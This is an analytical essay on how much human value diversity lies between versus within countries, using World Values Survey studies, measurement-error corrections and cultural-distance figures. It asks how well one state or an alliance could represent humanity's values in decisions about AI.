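Jackson and Medvedev's *Worldwide divergence of values* found that national averages have moved apart. They analysed answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries to the 40 questions about values that appeared in all seven waves of the World Values Survey, from 1981 to 2022. They put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1, calculated each country's average for each question and wave, and then took the standard deviation of those averages. A rise in the standard deviation over time means that countries are diverging on that question.

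It rose for 27 of the 40 questions. The seven on which countries diverged most were whether homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion are justifiable, and whether children should learn obedience. From the first wave to the last, the standard deviation grew by 141% for homosexuality, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for obedience. Across all 40 questions it grew by 28%, according to Talhelm (2026), in *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*

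Because variance is the square of the standard deviation, a 28% rise in the standard deviation between countries means the between-country variance grew by about 64%. If disagreement within countries stayed constant, a between-country share of 10% of total variance in the early 1980s would have become about 15%.

The early figures need caution, though, because one of Jackson and Medvedev's analyses had data for only 11 countries in the first wave and 52 in the seventh, and adding new kinds of country spreads the averages out even if nobody changes their mind. To deal with this, they also followed a fixed set of 33 countries. These countries were typically further from the world median in the 2000s than in the 1990s, and the distance did not change significantly in the 2010s. So the divergence is real, but it mostly happened before about 2010, and the 141% rise probably overstates it.

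Much of this divergence came from Europe, the Americas and Oceania, where average views on these seven questions became steadily more tolerant, while those in Asia and Africa stayed roughly the same. In some pairs of countries, views shifted in both countries. When first surveyed, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis said that obedience was an important quality for children. In the latest data, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis say so. With the two countries weighted equally, the between-country share of the variance rose from about 0.5% to 11%. Even so, a randomly chosen Australian and Pakistani would now disagree about obedience 49% of the time, no more often than two randomly chosen Pakistanis would.

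Values diverged between continents, but neighbouring countries became more alike. The link between two countries' proximity and the similarity of their values roughly doubled in strength between the first wave and the seventh. Countries with similar religions also had similar values, even after allowing for wealth and distance. Talhelm cites a comparable result from Europe, where countries inside the European Union converged between 1992 and 2011 but diverged from those outside it. So an alliance of neighbouring countries would add less variety in values than one might expect from its number of members.

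Jackson and Medvedev also found that the more the people of a country agree with each other, the further their average tends to be from the world median. Sweden and Norway, where most people accept divorce and abortion, are examples, as are China and Ghana, where people agree on other values. Indians and South Africans disagree more among themselves, and their averages are closer to the world's. This is partly arithmetic, since a country where 95% of people answer yes to a question that splits the world in half is both more united than the world and far from its average. Either way, a state chosen for the variety of its people's values would usually also have fairly typical values on average.

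Thomas Talhelm, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago, proposes that the divergence arises because money and technology give people more choice, which they sometimes use to act on values they already had. If he is right, further growth could keep pushing countries apart, although many scholars expected growing wealth to make cultures alike.

His idea deserves stronger evidence. The worldwide figures come from Jackson and Medvedev, so they do not independently confirm that earlier study. His own data come from China, where provinces that historically grew rice, a crop that required farmers to cooperate, have more collectivist habits than those that grew wheat. The correlation between rice farming and an index of such habits, which includes divorce and living alone, was 0.18 in 1982 and 0.38 in 2020. Only the 2020 correlation is statistically significant, but that does not show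 that the link grew stronger, especially with so few provinces. The index also measures how people live, which can differ from what they value.

One of Talhelm's examples of divergence actually shows convergence. He notes that the percentage of people in Hong Kong who want children to learn responsibility rose from 19% to 52%, while in Canada it fell slightly. But in Jackson and Medvedev's figures the Canadian percentage fell from 53% to 47%, so the gap between the two shrank from 34 points to 5. Acceptance of homosexuality is a better example of divergence. On the scale from 0 to 1, its average rating rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Both populations became more accepting, but the gap between them widened by half.

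Political rivalry could also drive countries' values apart, for instance when Russia's government promotes family values as an antidote to Western liberalism. In *Why globalization might be pushing cultures farther apart*, Talhelm replies that this would not explain why differences are growing inside China, though his reply depends on how reliable the Chinese data are.

### What the divisive questions have in common

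Vauclair and Fischer (2011) found that people's moral attitudes in the World Values Survey fall into two groups in different cultures, one concerning dishonest or illegal acts and the other concerning personal and sexual matters. They argued that whether morality is universal or depends on culture varies with the issue. The figures above fit that view. Sexuality has the highest between-country share in the data of Palikot and colleagues, and six of the seven questions on which countries diverged most concern sex, marriage, or the ending of a life.

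Palikot and colleagues suggest three reasons why some subjects divide countries more than others. First, older parts of human life have had longer to diverge. This fits religion but not child-rearing, which is just as old but on which countries mostly agree. Second, subjects with many causes may vary more than subjects with few. Third, evolution constrains some values more than others. Children die without care, so people everywhere value family, but people can have descendants under many different rules about sex. The team thought of these explanations after seeing the results, and none fits every subject.

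The third explanation depends heavily on question wording. As Palikot and colleagues point out, if the survey had asked whether people want a fulfilling sexual life, nearly everybody might have said yes. People in different countries tend to agree about a general good and disagree about the specific rule, particularly where religious doctrine or law already favors one answer. The American and Indian answers about equal opportunities and equal incomes follow this pattern. Religion is the main exception, since countries differ strongly even on the general question of how important it is in a person's life.

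How well people from a single country could represent humanity in decisions about AI would depend on which of these kinds of question comes up most. Many of the decisions would be new, such as how much research to hand over to machines, and no country has centuries of teaching on them. Views on science and technology have one of the lowest between-country shares in the table, so people from one country might represent humanity fairly well on such questions. They would represent it less well on what an AI tutor should tell a fifteen-year-old about abortion.

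## What measurement error and habits of answering do to the split

Between-country shares are calculated from recorded answers, which are an imperfect guide to people's values. Random errors, such as misheard questions, add to the variation within countries and so make the between-country share too low. Errors that affect a whole country, such as a misleading translation, can make the share too high or too low.

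### Random error

Let B be the true variance between countries, W the true variance within them and E the variance of random error. The observed share is B / (B + W + E), and the true share is B / (B + W). Reliability is the part of the observed variance that is not error, or (B + W) / (B + W + E). Multiplying the true share by the reliability gives the observed share, so:

true share = observed share / reliability

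Suppose the answers to a question have a variance of 100 units, of which 10 are real differences between countries, 40 are real differences between people in the same country, and 50 are measurement error. The observed between-country share is 10%. Only 50 of the 100 units are real, so the reliability is 0.5 and the true between-country share is 10% / 0.5 = 20%.

Correcting for even ordinary levels of measurement error can change the split a good deal. For example, *Differences in work values* (2014) used individuals' answers to questions about Hofstede's work values and found that about 85% of the variation was within countries. If the reliability of those answers were 0.7, the correction would raise the between-country share from 15% to 21%.

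Researchers can estimate reliability by asking the same people the same question twice. If nobody changes their mind in between, the correlation between the two sets of answers is the reliability. Falk and colleagues used such a figure in an appendix to the 2016 working paper on their survey of economic preferences. Countries account for 9% of the observed variation in risk taking, and they calculated that error would have to make up about 83% of the observed variation before countries accounted for more than half of the true variation. They compared this with earlier research by Beauchamp and others, in which the parts of this risk measure had a test-retest correlation of around 0.6. That implies that error makes up about 40% of the variation, about half the amount required.

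With a reliability of 0.6, the share for risk taking is 15% rather than 9%. The 15% is probably a little high, because a score that combines two questions is more reliable than either question alone. But people with little schooling may answer questions about gambles less consistently than the people in the test-retest research did, which would make the share higher.

Political attitudes show a similar shift. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman, 2026) combines nine international survey programmes and 23 national election studies to place 1.14 million people on four scales. The scales are social liberalism, economic left–right, anti-elite sentiment (distrust of institutions and a belief that they are corrupt) and democratic commitment (views about authoritarian rule and satisfaction with how democracy is working). The table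 compares the paper's corrected between-country shares with the uncorrected shares divided by the reliability.

| Scale | Uncorrected share | Reliability | Uncorrected share / reliability | Share as corrected by Ibrahim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social liberalism | 16% | 0.75 | 21% | 24% |
| Economic left–right | 7% | 0.69 | 10% | 12% |
| Anti-elite sentiment | 19% | 0.80 | 24% | 25% |
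| Democratic commitment | 18% | 0.67 | 27% | 42% |

The last two columns roughly agree for three of the scales. The small gaps are partly due to a second correction, which removes disagreement between surveys of the same country. For democratic commitment, 42% is probably much too high. Ibrahim and colleagues' scoring method pulls uncertain scores towards the world average, so the scores already vary less than people's true positions do. Subtracting the error variance then removes too much, especially where reliability is low. Dividing by the reliability avoids this, because shrinking all the scores by the same factor leaves the share unchanged.

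The variance of 11.6 in Americans' ratings of homosexuality also includes random error. If the reliability of those ratings were 0.8, about 9.3 of the 11.6 would be real disagreement.

### Habits of agreeing and of choosing extremes

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out. Psychologists call this acquiescence, and it is more common among older and less educated people. It also varies by country. *Clusters of cultures*, a study of questions about family and gender roles in Europe, cites evidence that Spaniards, Italians and Greeks acquiesce more than Germans, French and English people. Two populations with the same views can therefore get different scores.

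Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements whatever their content, varies mostly between people in the same country, so it need not inflate the between-country share. In *Acquiescence response styles*, Rammstedt, Danner and Bosnjak studied almost 40,000 people in 20 European countries and attributed 15% of the variance in acquiescence to national differences in corruption and collectivism. If no other national differences affect acquiescence, and it is unrelated to people's real views, it moves the observed between-country share for any question towards 15%. Suppose the real variance is 100 units and acquiescence adds 20, of which 3 lie between countries. A true share of 9% then becomes (9 + 3)/120, or 10%, and a true share of 31% becomes (31 + 3)/120, or 28%.

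The distortion is larger if acquiescence and the value being measured are correlated. For example, the World Values Survey includes the statement "men make better political leaders than women". If people in a traditional country are more likely both to believe this and to agree with any statement, their answers exaggerate how much their views differ from those in other countries. A statement that women make equally good leaders would understate the difference. Questionnaires that mix both kinds of statement largely avoid the problem, as do those that ask people to rank options or choose between them.

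A habit of choosing extreme answers can also raise or lower the between-country share. Suppose opinion in a country is evenly split and people answer 1 or 10 where other people would answer 3 or 8. The variance within the country more than triples, which lowers the share. But if nearly everybody in the country leans the same way, the habit moves the national average towards one end of the scale and usually raises the share.

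Researchers can adjust scores for both habits, but they risk removing real differences, because a population that answers emphatically may also hold its views strongly. *Response styles and personality traits* found that countries' answering styles correlate with their level of development, individualism and competitiveness, and suggests that the styles themselves have cultural meaning.

### Judging oneself against one's compatriots

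A man who calls himself very willing to take risks is probably comparing himself with other people, usually from his own country. This reference-group effect hides differences between countries. If everybody compared themselves only with their own country's average, every country's average answer would be the same and the between-country share would be zero, however much the populations differed.

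A partial effect is more plausible. Suppose people subtract 30% of the gap between their country's average and the world's from their answers. Each country's measured average would then be 70% as far from the world average as its true average is, and the between-country variance would shrink to 0.7², or 49%, of its true size. A true between-country share of 20% would appear as 11%.

The effect should be strongest for self-ratings and weakest for concrete choices, such as one between 100 euros today and 154 euros in a year. The results of Falk and colleagues fit this. Trust and negative reciprocity, the two measures based entirely on self-ratings, have the lowest between-country shares of the six, and patience, which depends most on concrete choices, has the highest. But six measures is a small sample, and there are other possible explanations. Trust, for example, is measured with a single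 question, so it probably contains more random error.

Fischer and Schwartz ruled out this effect, and habits of using the rating scale, as explanations for the agreement they found between countries. The survey in which respondents compared themselves with a described person should also make them less likely to judge themselves by national standards. The low between-country shares for Schwartz's values are therefore probably not caused by people comparing themselves with their compatriots. This evidence is less reassuring about other self-ratings, such as willingness to take revenge.

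### Translation and meaning

The wording of a question can distort the answers. Falk and colleagues tested their questions in trial interviews in 22 countries, with 10 to 15 participants in each. They replaced "lottery" with "draw" because the word troubled some Muslims, and "charity" with "good cause" because it confused people in Eastern Europe and Central Asia. Some participants in countries with high inflation said they would always take money today rather than later, which would have made them look impatient, so the final question told people to assume there was no inflation.

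Problems that remain after such trials usually raise the between-country share, because they add differences between national averages that have nothing to do with values. The reliability correction makes this worse because it enlarges these false differences along with the real ones. But a shared word such as "democracy" can hide real differences between countries, which lowers the share.

The choice of questions can matter as much as the translation. In the data of Ibrahim and colleagues, the same populations scored 0.61 standard deviations apart on social liberalism in the European Social Survey and the World Values Survey, and the difference ran in the same direction in all eight countries that both surveys covered. Successive rounds of a survey that repeats its questions differed by only 0.05 to 0.11 standard deviations. Comparing one country's European Social Survey results with another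 country's World Values Survey results could therefore show a large gap between two populations with the same views.

### Whether an index measures the same thing everywhere

Researchers often combine several questions into an index and then test it for measurement invariance, meaning that it works the same way in every country. The weakest form requires only that the same questions belong together everywhere. A stricter form requires each question to be tied to the underlying value equally closely in every country. The strictest adds that people who hold the value equally strongly should give the same answers on average, whatever their country. Unless the index meets this last requirement at least approximately, a gap between two national averages may reflect differences in how people read the questions.

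Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, tested an index that Christian Welzel built from World Values Survey questions to measure how much people want freedom from domination, for themselves and for others. Its 12 questions form four groups:

- whether children should learn independence and imagination rather than obedience
- whether divorce, abortion and homosexuality are acceptable
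- whether men should have priority in education, jobs and politics
- whether free speech and giving people more say should be national priorities.

Sokolov compared ten cultural zones in the 2010–2014 wave. The index failed even the weakest test, because in every zone at least one question was barely related to the rest of its group, or related to it in the wrong direction. Only the group of questions about divorce, abortion and homosexuality passed an approximate version of the strict tests, and it passed across all the countries in the survey. The comparison between countries is therefore relatively sound on sexual morality, the subject on which they differ most.

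Other indices also compare poorly across countries. Alemán and Woods (2016), whom Sokolov cites, tested the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map and found them comparable only among a small number of rich Western countries. Iurino and Saucier (2020) found similar problems with the older Moral Foundations Questionnaire in 27 countries, according to *A quantitative survey measure of moral evaluations of patient substance misuse*. *Context Matters* found that even within the European Union, people's interpretations of questions about solidarity with other Europeans and with immigrants differ across 21 member states.

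Welzel and Inglehart replied in 2016 that their indices describe societies rather than personalities. They argued that the questions can correlate poorly among individuals as long as national averages correlate and predict outcomes such as democracy. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, add that much of the questions' apparent failure to correlate is arithmetic. If 5% of people in one country accept homosexuality and 40% accept divorce, the correlation between the two answers cannot exceed 0.28, even if everybody who accepts homosexuality also accepts divorce. In a country where the figures are 50% and 60%, it can reach 0.82. The two questions would then seem to belong together only in the second country, although people in both understand them the same way.

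In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues reject several of these arguments as conceptually and statistically wrong. *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel and his co-authors' reply to their critics, gives a mathematical proof of the arithmetic point. The arithmetic is right for ordinary correlations, but it weakens Sokolov's result less, because his method treats the answers as rough categories of an underlying opinion and so partly allows for lopsided answers.

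Whichever side is right, these indices are a poor basis for dividing variation into within-country and between-country shares. If the critics are right, the national averages mix real differences with differences in how people interpret the questions. If the defenders are right, the indices measure something that exists mainly at the level of societies, so differences between individuals' scores don't measure the same thing. Calculating the shares separately for each question, as Palikot and colleagues do, avoids the problem of combining questions, but a single question gives no way to check whether people everywhere understand it the same way.

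### Missing people and missing countries

Surveys leave out some of the people who differ most from their country's majority. In Falk and colleagues' survey, the Emirati and Saudi samples exclude non-Arabs, who are more than half of adults in the United Arab Emirates and a fifth in Saudi Arabia. The Chinese sample omits Xinjiang and Tibet, and the Indian sample omits the north-eastern states. These omissions probably make countries look more uniform than they are, which raises the between-country share of variation.

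Missing countries are more likely to lower the measured between-country share. According to ESRA (2025), the programme of a European survey research conference, the World Values Survey and the European Values Study have covered societies with 92% of the world's population since 1981. Suppose the observed share is 10%, and the average for the remaining 8% of humanity differs from everyone else's by one standard deviation. Counting people equally, the share would rise to between 15% and 16%. This is an extreme case because one standard deviation is close to the gap between the highest and lowest national averages for some economic preferences. With a difference of half a standard deviation, the share would rise only to 11%.

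A country can also take part in a survey without being asked the sensitive questions. Ibrahim and colleagues have no social liberalism score for Algeria, Kuwait and Palestine, because the only survey in their data that covers these countries, the Arab Barometer, has no usable questions on the topic. If the countries without such questions are unusually conservative, the data understate the differences between countries.

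### Fear of answering freely

People who fear their government may give the answer it approves of. Suppose half the people in each of two equally populous countries hold the same opinion, but in one country half of those people hide it out of fear. A survey would then record the opinion among 50% of people in one country and 25% in the other, so the between-country share of the variation would appear to be about 7% when it is really zero. Fear can also lower the share if the approved answer is one that people elsewhere give sincerely. For example, autocrats often claim to run democracies, so praising democracy is usually safe in their countries.

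Ibrahim and colleagues report that Libya and Egypt are among the countries with the least disagreement about social liberalism. Fear of answering honestly could explain this, but so could real consensus, and the Philippines, Paraguay and South Korea also rank near the bottom for disagreement.

A list experiment can help tell the two apart. Researchers split the sample at random and give one half a list of, say, four harmless statements. The other half gets the same list plus a sensitive one. Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals their view of any particular one. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement. For a yes/no question, that percentage determines the variance within the country, so researchers could use list experiments in many countries to correct the between-country share directly. They would need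 large samples, though. With 600 people in each half and counts that typically vary by about one, the margin of error is around 11 percentage points.

### Values that no questionnaire asks about

Even a long questionnaire leaves out much of what people care about. Falk and colleagues looked for World Values Survey questions that could stand in for their own measures and found no plausible ones for returning favours or punishing unfairness.

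A survey can make a population look more united than it is by leaving out topics that divide it. Iraqis disagree less than most populations about social and economic issues, so a survey limited to those would suggest consensus. But Ibrahim and colleagues found that Iraqis are more divided over anti-elite sentiment than people in about 90% of countries. If questionnaires mostly cover what Westerners argue about, they understate the variety within other countries, and the between-country share of variation comes out too high.

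Other omissions have the opposite effect. Worldwide surveys need questions that make sense everywhere, so they tend to leave out duties that only one tradition recognises, such as particular obligations to ancestors. Countries may differ most on these values. No correction can estimate either effect, because the surveys never collected the missing answers.

### How far the shares could move

The table applies different assumptions to three observed between-country shares: 5% (typical of Schwartz's values), 10% (the average for economic preferences) and 31% (the average for questions about sexuality). The second column shows the case where half of the observed between-country variance comes from translation, fear or habits of answering, and there is no random error. The last column combines random error with the reference-group effect from the earlier example, which shrinks the national difference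 in answers by 30%.

| Observed share | Half of the country differences are false | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 0.6 | Reliability 0.6 and reference-group effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 6% | 8% | 16% |
| 10% | 5% | 13% | 17% | 29% |
| 31% | 18% | 39% | 52% | 69% |

For broad values and economic preferences, most variation is within countries under every assumption in the table. Correcting for random error alone would raise an observed between-country share of 10% above one half only if reliability were below 0.2, far lower than the evidence suggests.

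The result for sexual morality is less secure. The observed 31% would rise above half if reliability were below 0.62, which is possible for single questions. A figure near 40% is more likely, because many people have firm views on homosexuality or abortion and would probably give a similar answer if asked again. The 69% in the last column is too high for these questions, which ask whether an act is justifiable and so give respondents little reason to compare themselves with their neighbours.

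## How much of the world's value diversity one state or an alliance would contain

How much of the world's value diversity a state or alliance would contain depends on how its people's answers compare with everyone else's. Some countries are much more typical of humanity than others, and the between-country share doesn't capture this because it is a single figure for the whole world.

### Distances between countries

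Psychologists have run most of their experiments on Americans and want to know where the results might not apply. To help find out, Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020) measured the cultural distance of other countries from the United States, and also from China, in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*. They adapted the fixation index from population genetics, which compares how common each variant of a gene is in two populations, by treating each survey question as a gene and each answer as a variant.

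The answers came from 170,247 people who took the World Values Survey between 2005 and 2014 in 80 countries, which are home to about 85% of humanity. The questions cover politics, group membership, beliefs, social relations, law, money and sexuality, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Cultural and Psychological Distance*. For each question, the team divided the variance between two countries by the total variance in both, then averaged the results across questions.

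They first merged answers that point the same way, such as "very important" and "rather important". This keeps a national habit of choosing extreme answers from being counted as a difference in values, but it also hides differences in how strongly people hold a value. If everyone in two countries called family important, the distance on that question would be zero, even if people in one country cared about it far more.

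| Country | Distance from the United States | Distance from China |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.026 | 0.135 |
| Australia | 0.035 | 0.131 |
| Great Britain | 0.046 | 0.172 |
| Germany | 0.080 | 0.114 |
| Russia | 0.085 | 0.089 |
| South Korea | 0.092 | 0.073 |
| India | 0.093 | 0.106 |
| Japan | 0.115 | 0.118 |
| Nigeria | 0.130 | 0.222 |
| China | 0.150 | – |
| Pakistan | 0.178 | 0.240 |
| Egypt | 0.234 | 0.186 |

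Of the countries in the data, Canada is closest to the United States in values and Egypt is furthest from it. China and the United States are further from each other than either is from India.

Two of America's partners can be about equally far from the United States but much further from each other. Sweden is 0.115 from the United States and Colombia is 0.102, but they are 0.261 from each other, which is more than the distance between the United States and Egypt.

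Muthukrishna and colleagues also compared regions within large populations. The average distance between two regions is 0.11 in India, 0.09 in the European Union, 0.05 in China and 0.01 in the United States. The low American figure means that each region has roughly the same mix of views, but people within a region can still disagree about nearly everything. In fact, countries whose people give more varied answers tend to be closer to the United States, with a correlation of −0.75 between a country's distance from the United States and an index of how varied its people's answers are.

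On these figures, two Indian regions typically differ more than India and the United States do, but the Indian data look unreliable. *Supporting Information for Cultural Churn* uses the same index to measure change within a country over time. Between the fifth and sixth waves of the World Values Survey, the United States moved by 0.008 and India by 0.100. India's shift is larger than the distance between India and the United States, and values are unlikely to change that much in a few years. Changes in sampling, translation or interviewing more likely explain it, and similar problems could inflate the distances between Indian regions.

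### What a distance of 0.15 means

The paper defines the index in two ways that give different numbers. The general definition is the share of variance that lies between the two countries being compared, which equals 1 for two populations of equal size that disagree completely. The software package AnthroTools uses a formula with the same range, according to the documentation for its *cultFST*. But the paper's detailed formulas divide by the number of groups minus one. With two countries, this doubles the between-country variance, so complete disagreement gives 2.

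Muthukrishna and colleagues do not say which version produced their table. To show why this matters, the next table expresses some of the distances from the United States as answers to a yes/no question on which two populations of equal size lean in opposite directions.

| Country | Published distance | Split if the maximum is 1 | Split if the maximum is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.026 | 58% and 42% | 56% and 44% |
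| India | 0.093 | 65% and 35% | 61% and 39% |
| China | 0.150 | 69% and 31% | 64% and 36% |
| Egypt | 0.234 | 74% and 26% | 67% and 33% |

A rough check favours the version with a maximum of 2. The 79 published distances from the United States average 0.11. If that is typical of any two countries, the worldwide between-country share would be about 20% with a maximum of 1 and about 11% with a maximum of 2. The lower figure is closer to the 5–10% that Desmet and colleagues found for norms, values and attitudes. This is weak evidence, because the two teams used different questions and the United States may not be a typical country.

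Each version compares only two countries, so neither gives a share of the world's variance. A distance of 0.15, for example, does not mean that the United States lacks 15% of humanity's variety.

The distances can, however, show roughly how much disagreement a partner would add. Suppose the United States pools its population with one other country, and people disagree equally often within each country. The table shows how much more often, on average across the questions, two random people from the pool would disagree than two random people from the same country. It uses Worldometer's populations for 2026, and about 40 million for Canada.

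| Partner | Rise in disagreement if the maximum is 1 | If the maximum is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1% | 0.5% |
| India | 6% | 3% |
| China | 11% | 5% |
| Egypt | 23% | 10% |

China would add less value diversity than Egypt, partly because Chinese people would make up four-fifths of the combined population, so two people picked at random would be less likely to come from different countries. Most plausible allies have values closer to Canada's than to Egypt's, and would add very little.

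### Small differences on many questions

All this treats questions one at a time, which a well-known argument in genetics suggests can mislead. In 1972 the geneticist Richard Lewontin calculated that about 85% of human genetic variation lies within populations, and concluded that racial classification had almost no genetic significance. The statistician A. W. F. Edwards replied in 2003 that this conclusion did not follow from the figure. Many genes together can indicate where a person's ancestors lived much better than a single gene can, and often very well, because small differences between populations add up while chance deviations tend to cancel.

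The argument applies even more strongly to culture. Cultural distances between groups are about ten times as large as genetic ones, according to *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*.

Suppose that on every question, 60% of people in one country say yes and 40% in the other do, as in the earlier example. Suppose also that a person's answers to different questions are independent. We can then guess a person's country by checking whether they said yes more often than no.

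| Number of questions | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 101 | 98% |

Liew, Hamamura and Uchida (2025), in *Machine Learning Culture*, trained a program to tell Americans from people of one other country by their answers to up to 189 questions in the 2010–2014 wave of the World Values Survey. They then tested it on people left out of the training. Over 59 comparisons it was right 95.5% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. When the other country was China, the average was 97.8%. With only ten questions about values similar to Schwartz's, accuracy fell to 73% for Americans and Japanese, 75% for Americans and Chinese, and 82% for Japanese and Chinese.

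The program relied heavily on a few questions. In about half of the American comparisons, the most useful question was whether the person had signed a petition, which depends on opportunity as well as values. In about 70% of the Chinese comparisons, it was belief in God, the importance of religion or attendance at services. India was among the countries easiest to tell from the United States, even though the cultural distance between the two is below average. A program can use a few large differences that an average over many questions dilutes. It can also pick up on oddities in how a survey was run.

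In 2012, Michael Minkov and Geert Hofstede grouped regions by their values and found that the groups often coincided with countries. They argued that national cultures are very homogeneous. But Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt point out in *Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe* that Minkov and Hofstede compared regional averages and did not examine differences between individuals.

A population can be easy to identify and still contain nearly all the disagreement on each question. In the example, two people from the same country disagree almost as often as two people from different countries, no matter how many questions there are.

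The two countries differ much more in how people combine their answers. With 101 questions, about half the people in the second country say yes to 40 or fewer, but only about one person in 36,000 does in the first. If the first country had 340 million people, about 9,400 of them would have an overall outlook that is ordinary in the second. Real answers are correlated, so they carry less information than independent ones, and the contrast would be weaker. But a state could still have millions of people on each side of every issue and hardly anyone who combines the answers in the way that is usual elsewhere. This matters more for decisions about how a whole society should live than for decisions about a single issue.

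### How far outlooks overlap in Europe

Combinations of values overlap more in Europe than the example suggests. Magun and colleagues analyzed how 61,299 people in 33 European countries responded to 21 of Schwartz's short portraits. They used latent class analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of people who answer alike. The analysis did not take nationality into account, and it produced six groups.

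| Typical outlook | Share of Europeans |
|---|---|
| Prefers independence and novelty to tradition and security, and care for others to success and power | 10% |
| Strongly prefers tradition and security to novelty, and care for others to success and power | 9% |
| Puts care for others furthest above success and power, with a slight preference for tradition and security | 15% |
| Has only weak preferences | 38% |
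| Moderately prefers tradition and security to novelty, and care for others to success and power | 23% |
| Prefers novelty to tradition, and success and power to care for others | 5% |

Every country has people in all six groups, but in very different proportions. The group that puts care for others furthest above success makes up 36% of the French and 4% of Russians. In several countries the smallest group is 1% or 2% of the population, and Turkey has three groups that small.

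Magun and colleagues present this as evidence against Inglehart and Welzel's 2010 claim that differences between countries are much larger than differences within them. Inglehart and Welzel had drawn an ellipse on their map to show the typical spread of people within a country, and it covered only a tiny part of the map. Earlier work by Magun and Rudnev found the opposite for Schwartz's values in Europe, where national averages are close together compared with the spread inside each country. Both findings could be right, since the map uses questions on which countries differ unusually strongly.

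Six groups for a whole continent are very broad, so finding some members of each in every country is unsurprising. The largest group also partly reflects some respondents' habit of giving similar ratings to everything. The result is good evidence that people in different European countries share broad outlooks, but weak evidence about whether Sweden contains many people who think like a typical Egyptian.

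How much people disagree also depends on whether they are asked if an act is wrong or how severely it should be punished. *A New Way to Look at the Data*, a study of similarities between groups, gives the example of burning a religion's scriptures. People in many countries might agree that this is wrong but disagree much more about whether it deserves corporal or capital punishment.

### Three measures of what a group contains

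No single number captures how well a state or alliance represents humanity's values. Three measures are useful:

- Disagreement kept is the pairwise disagreement within the group divided by the pairwise disagreement in the world.
- Views present is the number of people in the group who hold each view.
- Proportions matched is the percentage of people in the group who could keep their answers if the group had to reproduce the world's percentages.

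The calculations below illustrate how the measures behave and give rough magnitudes, but they depend on rounded figures and on assumptions about missing countries.

Suppose that half of humanity says yes to some question. The table shows four groups of 100 million people each.

| Share of the group who say yes | Disagreement kept | Proportions matched | People who say no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 50 million |
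| 80% | 64% | 70% | 20 million |
| 95% | 19% | 55% | 5 million |
| 70% (two equal partners, at 80% and 60%) | 84% | 80% | 30 million |

The country where 95% of people share one view lacks most of the world's disagreement, but five million of its people still hold the minority view. That is enough for someone who only wants every view to have some supporters, but not for someone who wants a real contest between the two views.

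Disagreement kept can exceed 100%, because a country can be more divided than humanity as a whole. If 80% of humanity says yes to a question and a country is evenly split, the country keeps 156% of the world's disagreement. But its balance of opinion is quite different from the world's, so its score for proportions matched is only 70%.

The population-weighted average of disagreement kept across all countries equals the within-country share from the surveys. If the between-country share is 10%, the average person lives in a country that keeps 90% of the world's disagreement.

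### What more members add

An alliance keeps more disagreement than a single country because its members' averages differ. If n members have equal populations, the disagreement they keep is, on average:

W + s × B × (1 − 1/n)

B is the worldwide between-country share and W is the within-country share. The factor s is how much the averages of potential members vary, relative to how much the averages of all countries vary. It is 1 if members are a random selection of countries, and lower if they resemble each other.

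The cultural distances give a rough value for s. Australia, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and Spain have an average distance from the United States of 0.068, about 60% of the average for all countries. The table therefore uses 0.6 for an alliance of these twelve countries and the United States. Its last row shows the share for sexuality after correcting for random error, with a reliability of 0.8.

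| Between-country share | One average country | Thirteen similar democracies | Thirteen random countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 98% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 90% | 96% | 99% |
| 31% | 69% | 86% | 98% |
| 39% | 61% | 83% | 97% |

A single country already contains so much of the world's diversity in broad values and economic preferences that an alliance would add little. An alliance would add considerably more diversity on sexual morality, especially if its members were chosen at random rather than for their similarity. An alliance of two random countries would recover half of the diversity that a single country lacks, and an alliance of ten would recover 90%.

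The figures for the thirteen democracies could be too low, because distances from the United States may understate how far apart the other members are from each other, as with Sweden and Colombia. They could also be too high, because the United States has more people than any of its partners, and unequal populations reduce the disagreement in the pool.

### The United States, China, India and a democratic alliance

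Membership of a democratic alliance depends on which countries count as democracies. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg rates political systems every year. Democracy Without Borders reports that, in the 2026 ratings, 26% of people live in democracies and 7%, about 600 million, live in liberal democracies, a more demanding category. The Wire reports that V-Dem classes India as an electoral autocracy and no longer classes the United States as a liberal democracy. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) nevertheless describes the electoral side of American democracy as stable for now.

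An alliance of the United States and all the liberal democracies would have about 950 million people, or 11% of humanity. Adding India, which V-Dem calls an autocracy, would raise that to 2.4 billion, or 29%, and three-fifths of the alliance's people would then be Indian.

#### Homosexuality

Attitudes to homosexuality are a useful test because they differ so much between countries. The table below counts people as rejecting homosexuality if they rate its justifiability from 1 to 4 on a ten-point scale. By that measure, 83% of people reject it in China, 65% in India, 93% in Indonesia, 91% in Pakistan and 75% in Russia, according to Our World in Data's *Hostility toward homosexuality remains common in many of the world’s largest countries*. The counts and variance given earlier for the 2017 survey imply a share of roughly 27% in the United States.

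Together these six countries have 47% of the world's people. If the rest of humanity averages 70%, the figure for the whole world is also about 70%. The table uses that figure and is based on the assumptions that the other liberal democracies resemble the United States and that children would answer like adults.

| Population | Reject homosexuality | Disagreement kept | Proportions matched | People with the less common view |
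|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27% | 94% | 57% | 94 million |
| China | 83% | 67% | 87% | 240 million |
| India | 65% | 108% | 95% | 520 million |
| Alliance without India | 27% | 94% | 57% | 260 million |
| Alliance with India | 50% | 119% | 80% | 1.2 billion |
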